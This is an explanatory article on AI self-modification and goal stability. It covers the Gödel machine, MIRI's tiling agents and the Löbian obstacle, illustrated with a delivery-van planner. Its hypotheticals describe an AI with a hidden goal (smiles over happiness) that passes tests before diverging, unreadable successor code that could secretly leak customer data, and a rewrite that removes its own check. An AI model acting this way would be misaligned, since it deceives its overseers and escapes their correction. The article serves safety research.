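# Self-modification and whether an AI agent that was transparent when built stays so

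## What it means for a readable agent to rewrite itself

A computer program is self-modifying if it changes its own code. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes such programs as common and well understood. The subject gets harder when the program is an agent, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions by some standard, called its goal. If people write an agent by hand, they can read the code before they switch it on and work out what the agent will try to do. But if the agent then rewrites that code or builds a successor, they have read only the first version. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of that first reading still holds for later versions, and about what could make it hold.

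### Reading the code first

A small example will do for most of the basic ideas. A firm runs one electric delivery van, and a program plans its day. Each morning the program receives a list of addresses and carries out three steps:

1. List every order in which the van could visit the addresses.
2. Cross out every order that needs more charge than the battery holds.
3. Drive whichever remaining order takes the least time. (If none remains, stay in the depot.)

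This is a designed agent because people explicitly wrote its goal (least time) and its decision rule (try every order, cross some out, take the quickest of the rest). Someone can learn a good deal about it just by reading the three steps. The program ranks routes by time, so tolls and mileage don't affect its choice. Whatever addresses it is given, it will never start a route that, by its own figures, needs more charge than the battery has, because every order must pass step 2 before reaching step 3. Test drives couldn't establish this, since they would cover only the lists somebody tried. The reader still can't tell whether the program's figures for charge are right, or which route the van will take tomorrow, since that depends on tomorrow's list.

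An agent has design-time transparency if people can read its code before it runs and establish from it what the agent will try to do. This is a fairly modest property, since it doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's actions.

The builders of a trained system write a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on data. That adjustment produces the workings of the finished system, which no person wrote down. If the firm had trained a planner on ten thousand past delivery days, it could open the file and look at every number, but it could not point to a step 2. Many present-day systems combine readable code with a trained model. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), for instance, describes an agent that edits the readable program around a trained language model.

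### A rewrite as a replacement

The van program has an obvious weakness. Ten addresses have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a computer that checks a million a second gets through them in under four seconds. Fifteen addresses have about 1.3 trillion, which would take the same computer fifteen days. Suppose, then, that the designers add a fourth step:

4. Each night, write a candidate routine to replace steps 1 to 3. Run it on every list from the past month. If it picks the same routes as the present routine, in less time, delete the present routine and install the candidate.

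A candidate passes on Monday night, and on Tuesday the van runs on code that nobody has read. It is natural to say that the program changed itself, but we could also say that Monday's program built a second program, gave it control of the van and ceased to exist. Described this way, self-modification is a special case of building a successor, in which the successor replaces its builder. "Successor" here covers both the agent that exists after a rewrite and a separate new agent that the first one builds.

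The second description has become the usual one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has done much of the theoretical work on the subject. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why. Standard models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and whom nothing in the game can alter. Such models cannot represent self-modification. A real agent is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it, and its code sits on a disk that its actions can change. Its future self therefore has no special status among the things it can affect, and Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor with the same goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time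 embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) bases its mathematics on the same view, with an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment.

Yampolskiy reaches roughly the same point from an engineering perspective. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if each generation replaces most of the source code. He suggests that one way around the puzzle is to think of a system trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

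Described this way, Monday's program has to decide whether to hand the van to another program, and it has little evidence to base that decision on. It can compare the two routines' answers only on lists short enough for the old routine to finish, but the designers want the new routine for the long ones. More generally, the Vingean principle holds that an agent that builds a smarter successor cannot predict the successor's exact actions, and so must trust it on general grounds. Demski and Garrabrant point out that each agent has all the power in a different sense, the first because it decides exactly what the successor will be, and the successor because it is much more intelligent.

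Nothing so far protects step 4 either. A candidate could overwrite the nightly test along with the planner, and every later rewrite would then face a different test or none. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explicitly allows this kind of change. It describes a design for a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, which starts with one routine that solves problems and another that searches for proofs that a rewrite would be useful. A rewrite may replace both routines.

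### Goal, guarantee and legibility

Tuesday's routine could differ from Monday's in ways that are easy to confuse with each other. Each candidate below would pass the test in step 4.

Suppose the candidate picks the shortest route instead of the quickest. Distances are easier to add up than times, and on last month's lists the shortest route was always also the quickest. The new routine is half a page long and anyone can read it. It keeps step 2 word for word, so the argument that the van never sets out on a route beyond its battery's range still holds. But the agent now has a different goal, and the difference will show the first time roadworks make the shortest route slower than another. The rewrite fails goal preservation, which requires the successor to pursue the same goal as the agent that made it.

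A different candidate still looks for the quickest route and is just as easy to read, but it skips the battery sum. It allows any route under eighty kilometres, because no route that short has ever emptied the battery. The designers could prove the old limit from the code, but they can't prove this one, because it rests on a record that may not include a freezing day in the hills. The van might run for years without going flat, but the designers can no longer be sure that it will. This rewrite keeps the goal but loses guarantee preservation, because people can no longer prove of the successor a property they proved of the first agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the general problem and look for conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time.

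The candidate might instead be forty thousand lines of machine-generated instructions without one meaningful name. It comes with a proof, which a simple program can check, that it always returns a route the old routine could have returned if given enough time. The goal is the same and the battery guarantee still holds, but nobody can follow how the code works. The rewrite has destroyed only legibility, people's ability to read and understand the successor's code. Programmers already do something similar on purpose. Yampolskiy notes that they use self-modifying code to stop others from reverse engineering a program or to hide a virus from detection software, and these techniques change how the code looks without changing the underlying algorithm.

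The loss of legibility may be the least serious problem for the van, which drives just as well as before. But the proof covers only what somebody thought to check, which here was the route. If the forty thousand lines also copy the customers' addresses to another computer, the proof won't reveal it and no reader will catch it. When code is readable, people can notice problems they weren't looking for. A person who opens the shortest-route candidate will probably spot the wrong word in it within a minute.

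### What a proof can promise

The guarantee depended on what people could prove. A proof system is a fixed set of axioms, which are its starting statements, and inference rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Schmidhuber defines a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore check a finished proof step by step without understanding the subject, so a proof about forty thousand unreadable lines of code can still be useful.

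Arithmetic gives a short example. Write x′ for the number after x, so that 1 is 0′, 2 is 0′′ and 3 is 0′′′. Two axioms fix how addition works:

- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts from 0′ + 0′. The second axiom turns it into (0′ + 0)′. By the first axiom, 0′ + 0 is 0′, so the whole expression is 0′′, which is 2.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose someone adds the axiom 1 + 1 = 3. The system now proves that 1 + 1 = 3, but it also proves that 1 + 1 is not 3, because 1 + 1 = 2 and the usual axioms make 2 and 3 different numbers. From "1 + 1 = 3" it follows that "1 + 1 = 3 or the van can fly". Combined with "1 + 1 is not 3", this implies that the van can fly. The same argument works for any other statement, so an inconsistent system proves every statement. An agent that accepted rewrites based on proofs in such a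 system could accept any rewrite.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. If we delete the two addition axioms and keep 1 + 1 = 3, nothing contradicts that statement any longer, so the system is consistent, but it still proves a falsehood.

For an agent, falsehoods are more likely to come from the axioms about the world. Schmidhuber's machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial program, its environment and its goal. The van's axioms would include a figure for the charge each kilometre uses. If that figure is wrong in cold weather, the van will stop halfway up a hill even if the proof about its battery is flawless. So designers want a sound system, and an agent that relies on its successor's proofs needs some reason to think the successor's system is sound too. When both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem, a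 1955 result in logic, limits the agent's ability to prove this.

### Machines that design machines

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than this mathematics. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and at some stage to take control. It also records that the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. The version people still cite is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

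Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. John von Neumann had a related idea, which Yampolskiy quotes, that automata that build other automata produce degenerate ones below a critical level of complexity, but above that level each can produce something more complex than itself.

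These arguments are about ability, and Good's premises don't settle whether each machine would share its maker's goal or whether anyone could read it. He was not hopeful about legibility. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which sounds closer to a trained system than a designed one, and he declined to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would use.

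Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to co-found MIRI, said in a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI* (1999), that he had coined the later term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* adds that the rewriting is recursive, goes on without human intervention and probably starts from a minimal intelligence. If people write that starting program by hand, they can read it before it runs, but a rewrite can make it unreadable. Good's broader idea has meanwhile become something of a business plan. Leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI system design and build its successor, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

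Researchers have proposed three things that the designers of a self-rewriting agent could rely on. The first is proof, meaning that the agent should not change itself until it has proved that the change is safe. The second is the agent's own interest, since a rational agent with a goal has reason to avoid a successor that would pursue a different goal. The third is ordinary engineering and judgement. Paul Christiano defends this view in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, arguing that an AI able to reason as well as people do would handle self-modification as one more decision under uncertainty.

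## The case for designed agents that prove each change safe

If an agent has to prove each change safe before making it, someone must decide exactly what it should prove. Schmidhuber gave a very precise answer with the Gödel machine, which he meant to be the best possible problem solver. MIRI's researchers worked with a similar picture, but they wanted to know in advance that the agent's goal would survive a very long series of rewrites.

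### The Gödel machine

The machine runs in numbered time steps, ending at some step T. Its problem-solving routine can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher runs alongside this routine and produces pairs, each with a candidate program and a proof about what would happen if that program took over.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, a formula that gives each situation a number. In Schmidhuber's main example the number is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

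u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ], given s and Env

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward that arrives at step t, and E is the average over the ways the surroundings might behave, weighted by probability. The axioms also include a penalty for computation, so a program that wastes time scores lower.

The machine may rewrite itself only after it has proved a statement of one particular form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

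u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep the present program at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch both take time. A small routine compares the last line of the proof with the form of the target theorem. If they match and t₁ has not yet passed, the routine flips one bit in memory from 0 to 1 and hands control to the candidate, which may then overwrite the entire old program. The agent therefore accepts a proposed rewrite only if it has proved the target theorem for that rewrite. The proof can't contain an incorrect step, because only six instructions can alter the stored proof and none of them can insert one.

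For the delivery van, the target theorem would be that installing tonight's candidate leads to a higher expected total than keeping the present routine and continuing to search. The proof doesn't have to calculate either total. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one subroutine, which may be easy to prove worth the moment it takes to install.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to show that such a machine would not accept a small improvement if doing so meant missing a better one. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the present program, which would go on searching, so it already includes the value of any better candidate that the program would find later. If a much better one were likely to turn up tomorrow, waiting would have a higher value than switching, and the machine could not prove the target theorem. Schmidhuber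 assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument seems to need them to be sound, because a consistent system can still prove a false comparison between two programs.

He uses the same reasoning to explain why a later rewrite won't undo the benefit of an earlier one. The value of switching to a new program depends on everything that program will go on to do, including its own rewrites, so one proof covers every later generation. The machine can even replace its utility function, provided it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one.

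The word "optimal" promises less than it seems to, because it is relative to what the machine can prove and to how well it searches. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to pass over improvements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, on the grounds that people couldn't do much with such an improvement either. (People do adopt changes they can't prove, of course, and many of them work.)

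The search is also extremely slow at the start. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of time equal to a probability fixed beforehand. It is guaranteed to finish in roughly the time the right program needs, divided by that program's probability. If the right program is a hundred instructions long and each instruction is one of ten equally likely ones, the search could take up to about 10¹⁰⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will prove early on that it should speed up its own searcher.

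Yudkowsky made a different complaint in June 2013, that Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs was underspecified. He wanted a rule that an agent with limited computing power could follow. He had already rejected picking the best of all possible options, because such an agent can't do it, and accepting anything good enough, because that rule is too weak.

One way to understand the complaint is to suppose that the van's present routine searches so slowly that it would find nothing else for a year. Waiting then has very little value, so many candidates beat it. They include a careful planner that keeps looking for improvements and a slightly quicker one that deletes the proof searcher and never improves again. Both meet the criterion, and the van adopts whichever one the searcher happens to prove first. The criterion guarantees that the new program is better by the old program's standard,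 but the designers can infer very little from it about what the new program will be like.

### Borrowing from chip design

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) responded to the claim that safe AI is impossible because any capable AI could rewrite its code and remove its designers' constraints. He argued in part that being able to change one's goal is not a reason to want to. An agent that wants to keep its goal could still make a mistake while editing itself, and he based his answer to this problem on how engineers check computer chips.

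A chip of the time might have 155 million transistors, and its maker cannot patch it after it leaves the factory, so engineers prove that the design is correct. A person chooses the next intermediate result to aim for, a complicated theorem-proving program fills in the formal steps, and a simple program checks every step. The theorem prover needs a person's guidance because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially. People are much better at finding a route through a long proof, but they would miss an error somewhere if they had to read ten billion steps, so they leave the checking to a program that is as reliable on the last step as on the first.

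Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might be able both to invent large new designs and to verify them with extreme reliability. He thought this was one way for an AI to remain "knowably stable" in its goals through a large number of changes. He did not develop the idea in the chapter, but pointed to Schmidhuber for a related one.

The word "knowably" matters because an agent might keep its goal by luck, and Yudkowsky wanted reasons to expect that it would. People would need to understand the statement the AI proved, the axioms and the checker, but not the new code, as with the van's forty thousand machine-generated lines.

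Yudkowsky also argues in the chapter for starting from a design that people understand. A theorem by Henry Rice (1953) implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably, because they only have to design one circuit that they can say this about and don't have to judge arbitrary circuits. In the same way, a civil engineer can promise that a bridge will carry thirty tons without knowing anything about arbitrary heaps of steel. Yudkowsky feared that AI would instead be a pile of working algorithms that nobody understood in combination, and that its makers would believe it friendly without being able to explain what made it friendly.

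### Risk that comes back with every change

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version of the argument in June 2013, when MIRI released a draft of its paper on tiling agents. An agent design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, without limit. He wrote that proof was meant to keep any significant part of the total chance of catastrophe from recurring independently at each change, not to provide a feeling of absolute safety.

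The arithmetic shows why he cared about this. Suppose every change has the same probability p of ruining the agent's goal for good, independently of all the others. The chance that the goal is still intact after n changes is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

With a risk of one in a million per change and a billion changes, pn is 1,000 and the chance of survival is about e^(−1000), a decimal point followed by 434 zeros before the first nonzero digit. If the risk is one in a billion, pn is 1 and the chance is e^(−1), or about 37%. A 99% chance of surviving a billion changes requires a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change.

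| Risk per change | Goal intact after a thousand changes | After a million | After a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 37% | e^(−1000) |
| One in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a trillion | 99.9999999% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A risk that the agent runs only once does not grow with the number of changes. Say proofs from correct axioms never fail, but there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong in some way that matters. The agent then has a 99% chance of keeping its goal through one change and the same chance through a billion, because every change depends on the same axioms. If each change also carries its own risk p, and q is the chance of the shared mistake, the chance of keeping the goal through n changes is (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. Better axioms reduce q, but reducing p requires a very reliable way of approving individual changes.

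The strength of this argument depends on n and on what counts as a risky change. For an agent that makes a thousand risky changes, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per change is adequate, as the first column shows. Yudkowsky's example of a risky change was one to code that affects how the agent represents or interprets its goals, so adding an address to the van's list would not count.

### What tests can and cannot promise

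Failure rates this low are hard to establish by testing, even in the best case, where the changes are independent and of the same kind. To be 95% confident that its approval procedure lets a ruinous change through less than once in a billion changes, a firm would have to watch about three billion changes in a row without a failure. That result would support a figure no better than the 37% in the table.

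In practice the changes are of different kinds, and this was Yudkowsky's main point when he defended MIRI's approach at a meeting in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. He and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, met Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, along with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both went on to work on AI safety. Steinhardt doubted that the approach should rely so heavily on formal proof, and Karnofsky thought that people could solve such problems more easily once they had more advanced AI to experiment on.

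Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee when its assumptions hold. If draws from a barrel are independent and identically distributed, and a thousand have gone well, he would put the risk of the next one going badly below one in a thousand. But an agent that has behaved well ten thousand times in simulation and then acts in the real world is no longer drawing from the same barrel. Becoming much more intelligent would be an even bigger change of conditions.

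Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy but whose actual goal is to make them smile. While it is fairly weak, it can only get smiles by making people happy, so it passes every test. Later it learns to produce smiling faces directly and stops making people happy. Amodei objected that such an AI would have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood, because they knew how it had behaved so far but not what its goal was.

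This is why he said he feared failures in the programmers' understanding of the AI, not failures in the AI's model of the world. Mistaken beliefs tend to become obvious. A system that expects things to fall upwards makes bad predictions, and its healthy parts can notice and correct the fault, or else it stops working. But if a rewrite alters a tenth of the utility function, no observation will reveal the error, even though the other nine tenths are intact, and the AI will go on working just as competently towards a slightly different goal.

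As with the van's shortest-route candidate, someone reading the code could have told the two goals apart before the AI gained its new ability, though tests could not have. Yudkowsky made a similar point about image recognition. Programmers may know that a system recognised the last thousand cats, but they are less likely to foresee a failure if they can't look inside and find out why it succeeded.

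He said he would gladly accept a statistical guarantee of 99.999%, but he didn't believe that testing could get a superintelligent system even to 90%. He thought that if somebody had a sound calculation that gave 90%, a little more effort would probably add several nines.

### Proofs about the reasoning, not the world

A proof avoids the recurring risk only if its axioms are true, and axioms about the outside world, like the van's figure for charge per kilometre, are rarely exactly true. Yudkowsky accepted this, and told the 2013 meeting that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is poorly suited to the environment.

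Manufacturers take great care to make each transistor behave as either on or off, so a short list of axioms describes a chip's interior very well. When an agent rewrites its own code, the immediate effects take place inside the chip. Yudkowsky therefore proposed proving theorems about the agent's reasoning and leaving the environment uncertain. Although the van's designers can't prove that the van will get home, they could prove that a new routine adds up the charge correctly from whatever figures it has, and that it revises those figures properly when a cold day shows them to be wrong.

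The general version of that last idea is Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs using evidence. The calculations are too large for an agent to carry out in full. Yudkowsky hoped that an agent might instead prove that each change could be expected to improve its approximation, without adding a new chance of error each time. He was tentative about whether even this was possible. Muehlhauser compared it with current practice, where engineers formally verify certain core parts of a decision-making program but cannot verify anything against the real world.

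Hardware sometimes fails, as when a stray particle flips a bit, so p never quite reaches zero. Muehlhauser mentioned redundant hardware as a protection against this, alongside proof and testing. He compared the whole effort to sending a robot to Mars, but said it was much harder.

### Safety from the start

The participants at the meeting also disagreed about when developers must start designing for safety. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of giving a project that was about to finish a dangerous AI some results that would make it safe. He thought its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose architecture differs from that of a program meant to solve a problem with as little design effort as possible. He expected the easiest and fastest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning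 and narrower algorithms, and he did not think anyone who started from safety would build that.

Such an agent could include parts that people had not written by hand. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Amodei asked about a vision system that a company had trained on data. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one in a safe AI, as long as its learning algorithm was well understood and it only supplied beliefs about the world. He also did not mind where a proof came from, unless the source was a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement. He wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions and the parts that rewrite the system, because an error there can distort the purpose of every later version.

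His designed agent could contain trained components, but people would design the structure that held them. He thought it was much less promising to start with the trained parts and design the structure afterwards. Someone who already had a large system of trained parts might be able to salvage individual pieces for a safe AI, but probably could not add a safe architecture on top.

The goal was part of the structure that people would write. Yudkowsky imagined a "meta-utility function", a rule by which the agent works out what to value from what it learns about the world. The agent's concrete values could change with the evidence, but the rule would be explicit in the code. When Steinhardt asked whether making an AI safe came down to getting this function right, Yudkowsky estimated that this was 10% of the work. The other 90% was getting the rest of the AI right, so that the function would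 keep working throughout self-improvement. This rough personal estimate helps explain why MIRI worked on self-modification before anyone had a goal worth preserving.

### Was logic really easier to read?

MIRI's preference for explicit designs had support in the wider field. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013) lays out a view common among people who worked on reliable software, that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it and seeing how it works gives people more ways to check it. In a logic-based system, people usually write the knowledge and the rules of reasoning as separate statements with exact meanings. They can look for contradictions among these statements and sometimes prove that the system meets a specification. People can rarely tell from a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, why it gave a particular answer.

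The most capable methods were often the hardest to understand. Logical methods were used in safety-critical work such as medicine, but statistical methods were far more common.

Engineers had already used formal proof on real systems by then. Chip makers had taken it up more seriously after a fault in one processor's division unit cost Intel $500 million, and engineers had also applied it to all or part of flight control systems, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems. But its users were modest about what it could do. MIRI quotes a warning from 1993 that such guarantees are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. In one of the best-known industrial projects, engineers used formal techniques on only about a tenth of CICS, a large IBM system.

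MIRI had doubts about the common view as well, and left them open:

- Transparency may not survive an increase in scale. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) with two hundred nodes. With a hundred thousand of each, the network might be the better one to have, since people can at least ask it how probable it considers some statement.
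- The categories themselves may be the wrong ones. A programmer can express the same probabilistic model of the world in logic or as a network, so the label may not predict how readable the result is.
- Some of what looks like transparency may come from the software that people use to inspect a system, and better tools might make an opaque system a good deal clearer.

Scale is a problem for the designed agent, because its code may be short and readable at first but is supposed to grow. A hundred thousand machine-written rules could be illegible even if they were all written in logic.

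### Why the agent had to be a designed one

MIRI needed agents to be designed mostly so that a parent agent could prove things about its successor. A parent that cannot predict what its smarter successor will do has to judge it by its design, so it must be able to inspect that design and draw conclusions from it. It might be unable to draw any from a mass of trained numbers.

Such a proof also needed a definite goal to preserve. "The successor has the same goal" is an exact statement if the goal is a formula in the code, but not if the goal is only whatever tendency lies behind ten thousand good test results. An AI whose goal is smiles and an AI whose goal is happiness could fit those results equally well.

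Finally, proving a change safe requires an exact description of the agent and a formal statement of what it is supposed to achieve. A trained network's numbers can be written down exactly, and some things can be proved about them, but the formal statement is usually missing. A designed agent has one because its designers had to write it, though it may be the wrong one. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where an AI doesn't work the way its builders think, from philosophical failure, where they have built the wrong thing. Proof helps with technical failure, but it would preserve a badly chosen goal just as it would a good one.

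Yudkowsky wrote that the formal agents in his paper with Marcello Herreshoff were very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that something like mathematical proof might suit only certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development. They used first-order logic because it had well-developed tools for reasoning about proof systems, and they had only a crude extension to probabilities. Demski and colleagues have since sketched results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proof.

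Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worried that people might build a self-modifying AI without understanding what would keep it stable. They did not expect the difficulty they had found to stop anyone from building AI. Yudkowsky compared the work to chess. Someone who could not describe a program that plays perfectly with infinite computing power would be confused about the game itself and would have no hope of writing a practical program, even though the infinite program is nothing like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. He said he could not be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI. The simple case he and Herreshoff studied was an agent that acts only on proof and has to decide whether to build another agent just like itself.

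## Why a proving agent cannot approve an equally strong successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that, in the obvious formalism, an agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. The copy follows the same rule, so it should be just as safe as the original. But to prove this, the agent would have to prove that its own proof system can be trusted, and Löb's theorem rules that out. The paper calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

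### A job with two registers

Suppose an agent controls two registers, places in a computer's memory that each hold a number, and has to set them so that the numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12. It earns $20 if it gets them right, loses $1000 if it gets them wrong, and earns nothing if it leaves them untouched. Writing 2 and 6 earns the $20. If the agent writes 3 and 5, it loses $1000, because they sum to 8 but multiply to 15.

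The agent carries out an action only after proving, in a fixed proof system T, that the action will either set the registers correctly or leave them as they were. T contains ordinary arithmetic and some axioms about what each action does to the registers. Safe(b) is the statement that action b has one of these two results, and □φ is the statement that T proves φ, for any statement φ. So □Safe(b) means that T proves that b is safe.

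This rule is stricter than maximising expected earnings. An agent that maximised expected earnings would write a pair of numbers once it was about 98% sure of them, since a 98% chance of gaining $20 roughly balances a 2% chance of losing $1000. The proving agent won't write a pair without a proof, even if it is 99.999% sure.

Suppose the agent (the parent) could build a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T. The parent can't guarantee that the successor will find the answer. At best it can show that the successor will do no harm if it fails, which is why the rule counts untouched registers as acceptable. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent must first prove Safe(build the successor).

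### Reading the successor's design

The parent starts with the successor's code. Suppose only one routine in that code can write to the registers, and it runs only after a proof checker has accepted a T-proof that the proposed action is safe. From this the parent can prove:

for every action b: (the successor does b) → □Safe(b)

This step of the argument assumes the successor is transparent enough for the parent to establish from its design that it never acts without a proof. The parent doesn't have to understand how the successor searches for proofs, only how a finished proof leads to an action.

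Only the parent has to be able to read the code, though. Forty thousand lines of machine-generated instructions would be acceptable if the parent could prove this one fact about them. The formalism therefore assumes that each generation is transparent to the one before it, which can be true even if people cannot understand the code at all.

If the successor never finds a proof, it does nothing and the registers stay as they were. The parent only has to worry about what happens when the successor acts, so what it wants to prove is:

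for every action b: (the successor does b) → Safe(b)

This looks almost the same as what it has already proved, but the box has gone. To remove the box, the parent needs one more premise:

for every action b: □Safe(b) → Safe(b)

In words, whenever T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe. This is the step that fails.

The parent agent's argument fails even if T is sound. The designers believe that T is sound, or they would hardly have switched on the first agent. Fallenstein and Soares, who restate the problem for a slightly different kind of agent, point out that the designers would like the agent to justify its successor with the same argument they used to justify the agent. But that argument relied on T being sound, which the designers can believe from outside T but the parent has to prove inside it.

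An unsafe action shows how strong the missing premise is. Let b be "write 0 and 0". T can easily prove that b is unsafe, because 0 + 0 is not 8. For b, then, the premise amounts to the claim that T never proves Safe(b). An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T fails to prove even one, T is consistent. If the parent proved the premise in T, it would therefore also prove there that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system that contains basic arithmetic.

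Löb's theorem also blocks narrower claims that leave out the hopeless actions, such as the claim that T is reliable about actions whose safety is still an open question.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem came out of a puzzle about self-reference. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has no proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts that the logician Leon Henkin then asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Are they true? Martin Löb's answer in 1955 was more general than the question:

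If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove that it is reliable about φ only if it can prove φ. This settles Henkin's question. If H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, so by the theorem it proves H, and H is true.

The proof needs four facts about T, which hold for Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and for the usual systems that contain it:

- **Checking.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because checking a finished proof is only a calculation.
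- **Joining.** T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. One extra line joins the two proofs together.
- **Checking, inside T.** T proves □φ → □□φ.
- **Self-reference.** For any φ there is a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.

The sentence L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Arithmetic can express it because Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers.

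Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → φ). L implies □L → φ, so a proof of L can be turned into a proof of □L → φ.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ). This follows from line 1 by joining.
3. □L → □φ. If □L holds then so does □□L, which is what line 2 was waiting for.
4. □L → φ. Line 3 gives □φ, and the assumption turns □φ into φ.
5. L. Line 4 is equivalent to L.
6. □L. T has just proved L, and it can check that it has.
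7. φ. Lines 4 and 6 together.

Only line 4 uses the assumption. The lines before it hold for any φ, so T can always prove that if L is provable, so is φ. If T can also prove that φ is true whenever it is provable, then T can prove φ without any evidence about φ.

For the parent, let φ be Safe(b). If the parent could prove the missing premise in T, it would have □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(b) for every action, including writing 0 and 0. The parent would accept the first pair of numbers it considered and very probably lose $1000. If T is sound, the parent can't prove the premise, so it never builds the successor.

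Leaving out the hopeless actions doesn't help, because the theorem applies to each statement separately. If T can't already prove that an action is safe, it also can't prove that the action would be safe if T proved it safe.

This problem differs from Rice's theorem, which is about judging arbitrary programs, because here the parent has read the successor's code and proved that it follows the parent's own rule. Building nothing doesn't avoid the problem either, since Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as one more choice of successor. An agent that has to prove its future self will act safely therefore cannot use this argument to justify carrying on as it is.

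The register example is too simple to create the obstacle. The successor could add and multiply each pair before writing it, and the parent could prove from that code that no wrong pair gets through, without relying on any claim about T. The obstacle arises when no short calculation settles whether an action is safe and the successor has to rely on a general proof. Building another successor is such an action, because its effects depend on everything the new agent later does.

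### How general the problem is

Ahrenbach finds the same difficulty in the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge has the axiom that if an agent knows φ, then φ is true. It also assumes that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, and its axioms imply that whenever the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If we read □ as "the agent knows", these assumptions supply everything in Löb's proof except a self-referential sentence like L. If the agent can consider such sentences, the logic implies that it knows every statement, true or false. The usual logic of belief has a similar problem, although it assumes only that the agent's beliefs are consistent, not that they are true.

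A defender of these logics could ban self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people can think about such sentences, so a logic without them is a poor model of a human-like agent. That seems right, but the logics are a poor model of people in other ways too. For example, they assume that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, which no person does. The result shows that the obstacle doesn't depend on anything specific to arithmetic and that an ideal reasoner who checks its own reasoning will face it, but it doesn't show that people will.

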